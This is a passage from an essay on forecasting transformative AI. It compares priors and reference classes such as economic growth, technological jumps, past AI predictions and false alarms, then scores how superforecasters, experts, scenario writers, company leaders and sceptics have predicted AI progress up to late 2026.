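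He offers several signs that this century is unusual. For example, science may have advanced more in the past five centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first programmable computers less than a century ago. Such signs help pick out a period of a few centuries, but most of them would also have made the twentieth century look special. Someone who was certain that the most important century was one of the five since the scientific revolution, but had no way to choose between them, would give this one a 20% chance. That falls within Karnofsky's range, but the signs don't establish that the most important century is one of those five.

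### Why transformative AI needs a different prior

A forecaster can assign a low prior to "this is the most important century" without assigning a low prior to "transformative AI comes soon". Any number of centuries can contain a transformation as large as the industrial revolution, though only one can be the most important. They might be certain that AI will transform the economy by 2036 and still expect some later century to matter more. It would also be strange to lower the probability that engineers will build transformative AI in the next ten years because humanity might survive for another billion.

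The two claims are still connected for people who think AI would determine humanity's future. Karnofsky gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Together, these estimates imply at least a 25% chance of both outcomes if transformative AI arrives.

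A sceptic can challenge Davidson's central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. If this century has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important, and transformative AI would have a 25% chance of making it so, then transformative AI has at most a 0.4% chance of arriving this century. Davidson's estimate is 50 times higher. Anyone who accepts all three starting probabilities has to revise at least one.

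The 1 in 1,000 figure should change first, because it treats this century like earlier ones that had no computers or AI researchers. But the sceptic's argument does show that anyone who claims AI will settle the future for billions of years has a lot to explain, much more than a forecaster who expects AI only to transform the economy.

### What a chance far below 1% would require

Some sceptics, like the one who gave superintelligence "way less than 1%" in any single decade, would think even a prior of 2.6% much too high. The average chance per decade must be tiny if there are thousands of possible decades. But giving every decade a 0.1% chance implies a 90% chance that nobody will succeed in the next thousand years, which is a much bolder claim.

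Under Davidson's formula, a sceptic who gives AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving in the ten years after 2026 must put its chance of arriving in the first year of research, 1956, below about 1 in 920. This amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI would more likely than not take over nine centuries. For a figure of 0.1%, the equivalent wait is almost ten thousand years. Davidson considers the nine-century belief to be at the edge of what is reasonable. The ten-thousand-year belief is hard to defend, since people went from the first programmable computer to machines that compete with humans at recognising speech and images in well under a century.

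Counting failed years from a much earlier date would also lower the probability. People have always tried to make work easier, so perhaps the search for AGI began with the first cities. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a failed attempt, the probability of AGI in the next decade is about 0.14%, whatever the value of f. But this gives a year in ancient Mesopotamia the same weight as a year of modern computer science. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, the probability for the next decade is then between 1.7% and 1.9%.

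A sceptic might instead think that AGI is impossible. To lower the probability from 2.6% to below 1% for this reason alone, they would have to be more than 62% confident that it is impossible. The existence of human brains is a strong argument against being that confident.

The best way to reach a very low probability is to assume that several separate breakthroughs are still missing. Suppose there are three, that researchers have worked on each since 1956, and that success with one doesn't change the odds of the others. Even if Laplace's optimistic rule applies, giving each breakthrough a 12.3% chance in the next ten years, the chance of making all three in that time is 12.3% cubed, or about 0.2%. The chance of making all three within a century is still 20%. A sceptic can therefore think AGI very unlikely in the next decade without claiming that it is thousands of years away.

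The argument depends on the breakthroughs being independent. Davidson points out that the result would be the same if researchers had begun with 1,000 separate problems and already solved 997 of them, although most people would take that as evidence that the last three could be solved soon. Progress on one part of intelligence may also help with the others. If a single discovery would provide all three remaining breakthroughs, the chance returns to 12.3%.

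A sceptic who makes this argument also has to say which breakthroughs are missing, and that requires looking at what AI systems can and can't do. The argument may turn out to be a good reason for a probability far below 1%, but that probability would no longer be a prior calculated just by counting decades. The choice of starting probability affects how strong later evidence has to be. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 37 is enough to raise the probability of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to about 50%, but starting from 0.1% it would take a ratio of 999.

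## Which past cases to compare advanced AI with

A forecaster could take a base rate from years of unsuccessful AI research, decades of economic growth, new technologies, or earlier predictions that the world was about to change. Each of these sets of past cases is called a reference class, and they give very different base rates. The reference class problem is that every event belongs to many such classes, and probability theory provides no rule for choosing among them.

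In 2015 forecasters had to judge whether Greece would leave the eurozone, which no country had ever done. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that although the event looked unique, it also belonged to several familiar classes, each with its own rate: failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that choosing past cases is much harder for AI than for car insurance. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past accidents it uses, and the insurer can tolerate that. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents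 that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They are right about extinction, but transformative AI is a slightly easier case because the economy has gone through great transformations before, though only a few times.

### What people mean by the outside view

A forecaster takes the inside view when she works from the details of a case, and the outside view when she works from what happened in similar cases. A couple planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the days each job should need, or by asking how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1979 that people rely too much on the inside view and forecast better when they also take the outside view.

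The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that the term has spread to methods that have little in common. People use it for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to a large group of experts, correcting for a bias by guesswork, and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views.

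Kokotajlo mainly worries that calling a method an "outside view" gives it the good reputation of reference classes even when it has no track record. He recommends dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead. One reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse the word "truth", and that asking what someone means by "outside view" would be enough. Another commenter thought the terms mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

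A forecaster who hears "on the outside view, this is unlikely" should ask which past cases the speaker has in mind. Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which rests on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, most comparisons between AI and the past are analogies.

### Two centuries of steady growth

The most common reason for doubting near-term transformative AI is that the economy doesn't change that fast. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. The world economy has never grown by more than 30% a year, which is how *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth.

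If each of the 20 decades since the 1820s counts as a failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives explosive growth a 1 in 22 (4.5%) chance in the next decade. The rule usually overestimates the chance of events that looked hard from the start. But 20 decades without explosive growth are too few, on their own, to justify a probability of practically zero.

Economists who forecast growth mostly use this reference class. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had in effect chosen the reference class for them by showing them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, and by not asking about explosive growth or mentioning AI as a possible cause.

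The class also has a convenient starting date. By 1820 the industrial revolution was well under way in Britain, so a record that begins then leaves out the last time growth changed dramatically. Karnofsky estimates that the economy could keep growing at its present rate for at most about 80 more centuries. Steady growth must therefore end eventually, though that doesn't make a change likely by 2036.

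### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Over a longer period, growth has sped up. In the figures Davidson uses, the growth rate of the world economy first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the next took about five hundred. Someone who extended the pattern would expect growth of 30% a year within decades.

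Roodman makes the idea precise. At its simplest, his model is:

**growth rate = s × (size of the economy)ᴮ**

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is steady. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data going back to 10,000 BC, is 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years.

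Roodman's full model adds random shocks. It gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a probability of about one in 10⁶⁹ that no explosion ever happens. Roodman knows that infinite output is physically impossible, and he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could grow enormously or collapse. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. The chance by 2036 must be lower, but it would still be far above any figure based on the last two centuries.

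However, curves of this shape have a bad record. A 1960 population model of the same kind reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though its creators were evidently joking about the exact date, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Population growth stopped following the curve. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

In a stranger example, Grace (2020) found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had been following a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

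Roodman's curve also gives a later date for the explosion when it is fitted to more recent data. The date is 2010 with data up to 1970, 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019.

Davidson has a good explanation of past economic growth. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. From about 1880, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, which broke the loop. Growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory implies. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, extra output could buy more AI systems, and the loop would start again.

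This makes the long record much more useful for predicting how advanced AI would affect growth than for predicting when it will arrive. If the loop is broken until machines can do nearly all human work, past acceleration is no evidence that they will be able to do it by 2036. Davidson's conclusions are cautious. He gives more weight to steady growth over short periods and to acceleration over long ones, and a review of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* quotes him as giving at least a 10% probability to AI causing explosive growth this century.

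The same history also gives a very low probability if forecasters count events instead of fitting a curve. Growth has jumped at least twice in the last 10,000 years, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two events in 1,000 decades imply a chance of about 0.3% for the next decade. This method treats a jump as equally likely in a Bronze Age decade and a decade with computers. Hanson instead adds the spread of toolmaking as an earlier jump, observes that each new phase grew much faster than the last, and suggests that the economy will double in a matter of days in the next phase. With so few cases, this is an analogy, even if it produces a precise number.

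### How long electricity took

Even if engineers build AGI soon, the rest of the economy still has to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, as those of electricity did. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, and the need to rebuild is the main reason higher productivity lagged electrification by two to four decades. On this view, AI's effects can spread only as fast as people, companies and laws can change.

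Steam engines, electricity and computers all took decades to transform the economy, so the base rate for doing so within ten years of commercial use is zero out of three. Three cases are too few to give a meaningful percentage. The comparison also depends on the starting date chosen for AI. Counting from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI will have had 14 years by the end of 2036. Counting from 2012, when a program called AlexNet persuaded most researchers that neural networks worked, it will have had 24 years, which is within the range for electricity.

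A believer can also object that an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, whereas an AI system might write the new software, train the staff and plan the reorganisation. It would still have to wait for regulators, construction and customers who prefer dealing with people. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that past technologies offer qualitative insight into AI. The comparison with electricity works best that way, because it gives good reason to expect delays but is a poor guide to their length.

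### Sudden jumps in technology

Some technologies improve in sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for such jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the old rate. If a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and suddenly rose by 200, the jump was worth 100 years of progress.

The group studied 38 trends. Twelve of them (32%) had at least one jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend and equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, which would be a 1% chance per decade.

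That figure is more like an upper limit, because the researchers went looking for jumps, starting from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden (AI Impacts, 2019). In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of them had made a big jump. Assuming that a third of those would survive closer study, he got 4 out of 50, or 8%, compared with 32% in the selected sample.

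His yearly rates also depend heavily on the time span. The average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years counting from the first mention of each technology, but 88 years counting from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The second figure implies a yearly rate about twelve times as high from the same jumps.

A jump in progress also doesn't necessarily transform the world. The first transatlantic cable was worth about 2,000 years of progress in sending a short message, but it failed after about a month, and a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI could also transform the world while progressing on trend. AI Impacts found no big jump in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, although programs went from losing to the best human players to beating them easily.

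Steady progress in one measure can cause a jump in another. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 their range reached the width of the ocean, and the record speed roughly quadrupled. AI that can do 90% of a job might similarly have little effect until it can do the last 10%.

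One commenter on Sempere's post thought the distinction between gradual and discontinuous progress was of little use, since almost anything looks gradual to a specialist with the right graph. He asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. This is a fair point about how prepared people will be, but it doesn't help much with predicting dates. On timing, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, though it calls the question open.

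### Past predictions of human-level AI

Muehlhauser (2016) found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. He read histories of the field and tracked down the original predictions to check the claim, often made by sceptics, that AI has always been twenty years away.

Some of the predictions from that period were as bad as people remember. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

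But people have exaggerated how much hype there was. The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* article, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon's famous claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years comes from a passage predicting that people would keep an advantage in many jobs.

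Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The last group was right, since 2022 passed without human-level AI. Muehlhauser also notes that most early papers gave no dates, and that optimists may have been more eager than doubters to publish their predictions.

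The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. One collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against promising too much. So up to 2016 there was only one clear wave of overconfidence about human-level AI.

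In that wave, a small group of brilliant people who knew the technology best were wrong for a shared reason. Many of them thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the essence of intelligence. Their predictions therefore count as roughly one failure rather than a dozen, but that failure is still instructive because the same sort of expert is the most confident now.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI research, published a critique of the field that its researchers hardly answered. Muehlhauser finds it largely correct about the methods of the time. He is much less impressed by an earlier critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, who misapplied a theorem of logic. Dreyfus differed in understanding why those particular methods would fail, which is an inside view.

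Failed predictions also provide less evidence about the date of AGI than they seem to. Whether AGI first arrives in 2035 or 2135, every earlier deadline will have failed. The failures are evidence about how reliable the forecasters were, but otherwise they show only that nobody has built AGI yet, which the prior based on years of research already includes. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) also found that people often stated older forecasts too vaguely to score.

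### False alarms

A related argument is that earlier predictions of catastrophe were false, so the present one is probably false too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but they didn't. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it later that year without any disaster.

The blogger Scott Alexander has replied to this in two ways. One reply is that a list of groundless fears only shows that fears can be groundless, which nobody disputes. A base rate would also have to count the warnings that came true. Someone could argue just as well for the opposite conclusion by listing warnings that people ignored before wars, epidemics and financial crashes.

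His other reply concerns a process that becomes dangerous at some unknown point. A careful person will start warning before that point, and every warning except the last will be false, so their track record will consist entirely of false warnings when the danger arrives.

How much the false alarms should reassure anyone depends on the kind of danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is, it will strike at exactly one of 20 steps, each equally likely. The chance that it strikes at the first step is 2.5%. After nine safe steps, each a false alarm, the probability that the danger is real has fallen to 35%, but the chance that it strikes at the next step has risen to 3.2%, because a real danger would have to strike at one of the 11 steps that remain.

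If a real danger instead has the same 5% chance of striking at every step, nine safe steps lower the overall chance of harm at the next one from 2.5% to 1.9%. Alexander's reply is therefore strongest when each step goes further than the last, as when a doctor keeps raising the dose of a drug, and weaker when people repeat the same warning though nothing has changed. Increasingly capable AI systems fit the first case fairly well.

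The class has other problems. Some alarms look false because people acted on them, as when programmers spent years fixing the year-2000 bug before the date arrived. And if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

False alarms weaken the testimony of people who keep raising them, as the sceptic argues. But a worthless warning leaves the prior unchanged, so even a long record of false alarms can't by itself make the claim less likely than it was before anyone gave a warning.

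Some early enthusiasts have also been right. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls people he knew who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought it was a bad bet, but now says it succeeded more than he could have imagined. They include Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who all became influential in the field. People who made similar bets on other technologies and lost are harder to remember, so these cases don't provide a base rate, and neither does the list of false alarms.

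### Rutherford and Szilard

Believers' favourite case is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". A newspaper report of the speech annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, and within weeks he had thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could split an atom so that it released two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934. Physicists built the first working reactor in 1942, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945.

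Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released, because nearly all of them missed. But he mistakenly treated a limit of those methods as a limit on what anyone could do. An expert's dismissal can fail very quickly when someone finds a new mechanism, as his did. Nuclear weapons also produced one of the clearest jumps AI Impacts identified. Explosives had become about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years, then became about two thousand times as powerful at once.

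People retell stories of scientists wrongly dismissing an invention because they are striking. Suppose that leading scientists have confidently dismissed 1,000 proposed inventions and were wrong about 10. A book of famous mistakes would contain all 10 and none of the other 990. Its readers would think that expert dismissal is almost a good sign, even though the experts were right 99% of the time.

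The same field also produced a prediction that was too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. Even Szilard needed luck, because he didn't know which element would sustain his reaction, and other scientists discovered uranium fission five years later. Rutherford's error is a reason not to put the probability of transformative AI at zero just because eminent people dismiss it, but it doesn't help forecasters choose between 1% and 50%.

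### Choosing a class without choosing the answer

The best protection against choosing a convenient example is to write down which cases belong in the class before looking at how they turned out. Sempere, for example, used a ready-made list, and his rate of large, clear jumps was a quarter of the rate among trends picked because they looked promising. A forecaster interested in expert dismissals could check every prediction in an old volume of a scientific journal.

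Forecasters need to search for failures as thoroughly as for successes, because failures leave fewer traces. Few people write histories of inventions that didn't work or quote the sceptics who were right about them. When the failures can't be found, the success rate among known cases is only an upper limit, and AI Impacts treats its own figures this way.

It also helps to try several reference classes and see how much the answer changes. The table gives rough chances for a single decade, all from simple counts except the one from the fitted curve.

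| Past cases | Event counted | Chance per decade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 decades since the 1820s | Explosive growth | 4.5% | Starts after the last great change |
| The last 1,000 decades | A jump in economic growth | 0.3% | Treats ancient decades like modern ones |
| World output since 10,000 BC, as a fitted curve | Growth above 30% a year | Below 50%, but high | The predicted date keeps moving |
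| 38 technological trends | A jump worth a century | 1% at most | A jump need not transform anything |

Averaging the estimates would be a mistake because the fitted curve would dominate the result, and its earlier predicted dates were wrong. The counts range from 0.3% to 4.5%, which includes the 2.6% calculated from years of AI research. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rows count different events and two of them rely on the same economic history. Still, a few per cent is a reasonable starting point. A forecaster would need to defend the curve to start near 50%, or find a reference class with far more cases than history provides to start at one in a million.

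## Who has forecast AI well so far

History suggests a starting probability of a few per cent, but forecasters can't use it to decide whose opinion about AI to trust. Since 2022, several groups have made numerical forecasts about AI with specific dates, and many of those dates have passed.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 people spent four months forecasting the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts in these subjects. The organisers have since scored the forecasts on the first 38 questions to be settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

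Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Three other questions were about how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

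The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast was lower than the superforecasters', and so less accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress on AI, where it made them more accurate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the tournament gives no reason to think that experts forecast better in general.

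Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. Predicting no change worked for most questions but did terribly on AI test scores.

### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about how far AI would advance by the end of the year. Most had worked on AI or studied it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

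| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

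These enthusiasts did fairly well on test scores and badly on revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the error. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting figure.

Other forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 the panel forecast how AI would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that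 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected, but a comment on the result points out that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15 and that earlier models had together already solved 3, so the gain was only two problems.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI passed that figure a year early and had reached 94% by September 2026. The research organisation METR also measures AI's "80% time horizon", the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that AI completes four times out of five. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

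Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores. Progress on a test usually follows an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next year will guess far too low.

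The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at only 5%.

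In September an OpenAI model produced a proof that appears to solve one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd warns that full validation could take years. But in November a mathematician at Anthropic, after working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which according to Williams has already passed an independent check. The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. A single event that forecasters had put at 5% proves little, since such events should happen one time in twenty. But this miss is harder to excuse because so many of their other errors about AI were in the same direction.

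Forecasters have consistently underestimated AI's test scores, but they have not always underestimated its progress overall. In an earlier survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged six years later that they had got the overall pace "just right". *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a 2023 analysis, found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

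### Two scenarios by Kokotajlo

Some people did expect rapid progress. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. This is impressive for a five-year forecast, but people remember it because it did well. Nobody has collected the other scenarios from 2021 and scored them all the same way.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in the spring of 2025, is a better test because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and rapidly becoming superintelligent. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after it, between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. The scenario's own authors made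 this estimate, and they are not neutral judges. However, anyone can check that they were too cautious about how much the largest AI company would earn. The scenario had it earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

AI 2027 describes the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median dates implied. A month after publication, one of them revised the model behind AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) and moved his date for a superhuman programmer noticeably later. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again. The scenario has so far held up for the years in which it predicted steady improvement, but its most extraordinary predictions are for 2027 and later, and nobody can score those yet.

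### Company leaders and their missed dates

Todd also finds that, over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

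AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that records well-known predictions and has AI models check its verdicts. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, the only success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. It marks predictions by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as missed. Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

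Musk wrote "probably" and Altman wrote "may", so one miss each is forgivable. But if all three leaders meant a probability of 70%, and their predictions were independent, all three would miss only about 3% of the time (0.3³). If they meant 40%, all three would miss 22% of the time. Either they were overconfident or they meant much lower probabilities than most listeners heard.

The fourth and most famous miss is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and they are still in short supply. The Ledger counts the prediction as a failure because AI did not displace radiologists, but Hinton was both giving career advice and making a claim about AI's ability. The advice was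 plainly bad. The claim about ability was early, and how early depends on how much of a radiologist's job it covers.

Hinton gave his own explanation in a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the profession on one former student, who disliked people and only interpreted scans. He now counts about a hundred approved AI systems for interpreting scans and says AI is replacing that part of the work.

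Todd and the Ledger reach such different verdicts mainly because they score forecasts differently. Suppose a company leader says AI will do something within six months, a sceptic says it will happen within twenty years, and it happens after twelve months. A judge who checks only whether each deadline held would mark the leader wrong and the sceptic right. But the leader's date was off by six months and the sceptic's by nineteen years, so the leader would score better if the judge measured how far each date was from the truth.

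Scoring forecasts by whether the event happens before the deadline favors distant dates. The researchers who expected AI to solve a great mathematical problem by 2054 count as correct, although they had no idea it was about to happen. Scoring forecasts by how late the event happens favors optimists, because a delay can be measured only once the event has happened. A prediction that never comes true should get a very large penalty but gets none, and nobody can say how late Musk's prediction is while people still dispute whether AI is smarter than any single human.

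A fairer method is to ask forecasters for probabilities and score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Company leaders rarely give probabilities, so this method can't settle how well they forecast.

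Todd is right that the leaders' dates have recently been more accurate than the superforecasters', but his ranking covers only 18 months. Progress happened to follow the faster of two possible trends during that time, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done well. Todd also has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he is frank about his own misses.

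His rule of thumb is also hard to extend. Something promised in six months that takes eighteen is a year late, but it also took three times as long as promised. Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If leaders' errors are a fixed number of months, the outer date moves from ten years to eleven. If their errors grow in proportion, it moves to thirty. Most of the argument about transformative AI is over that difference, and eighteen months of short-term promises aren't enough to tell which pattern holds.

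### The sceptics' record

Well-known sceptics have predicted AI's capabilities less accurately than superforecasters. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that language models could not add one trophy to two trophies. Scott Alexander replied that larger models would be able to, which the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted. GPT-4 did it the next year. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander collects these statements in an open letter to Pinker. He chose them as Pinker's opponent in the dispute, but they are fair examples of the common mistake of treating AI's current failures as permanent.

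Marcus made a clearer error in 2025. Todd recounts that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

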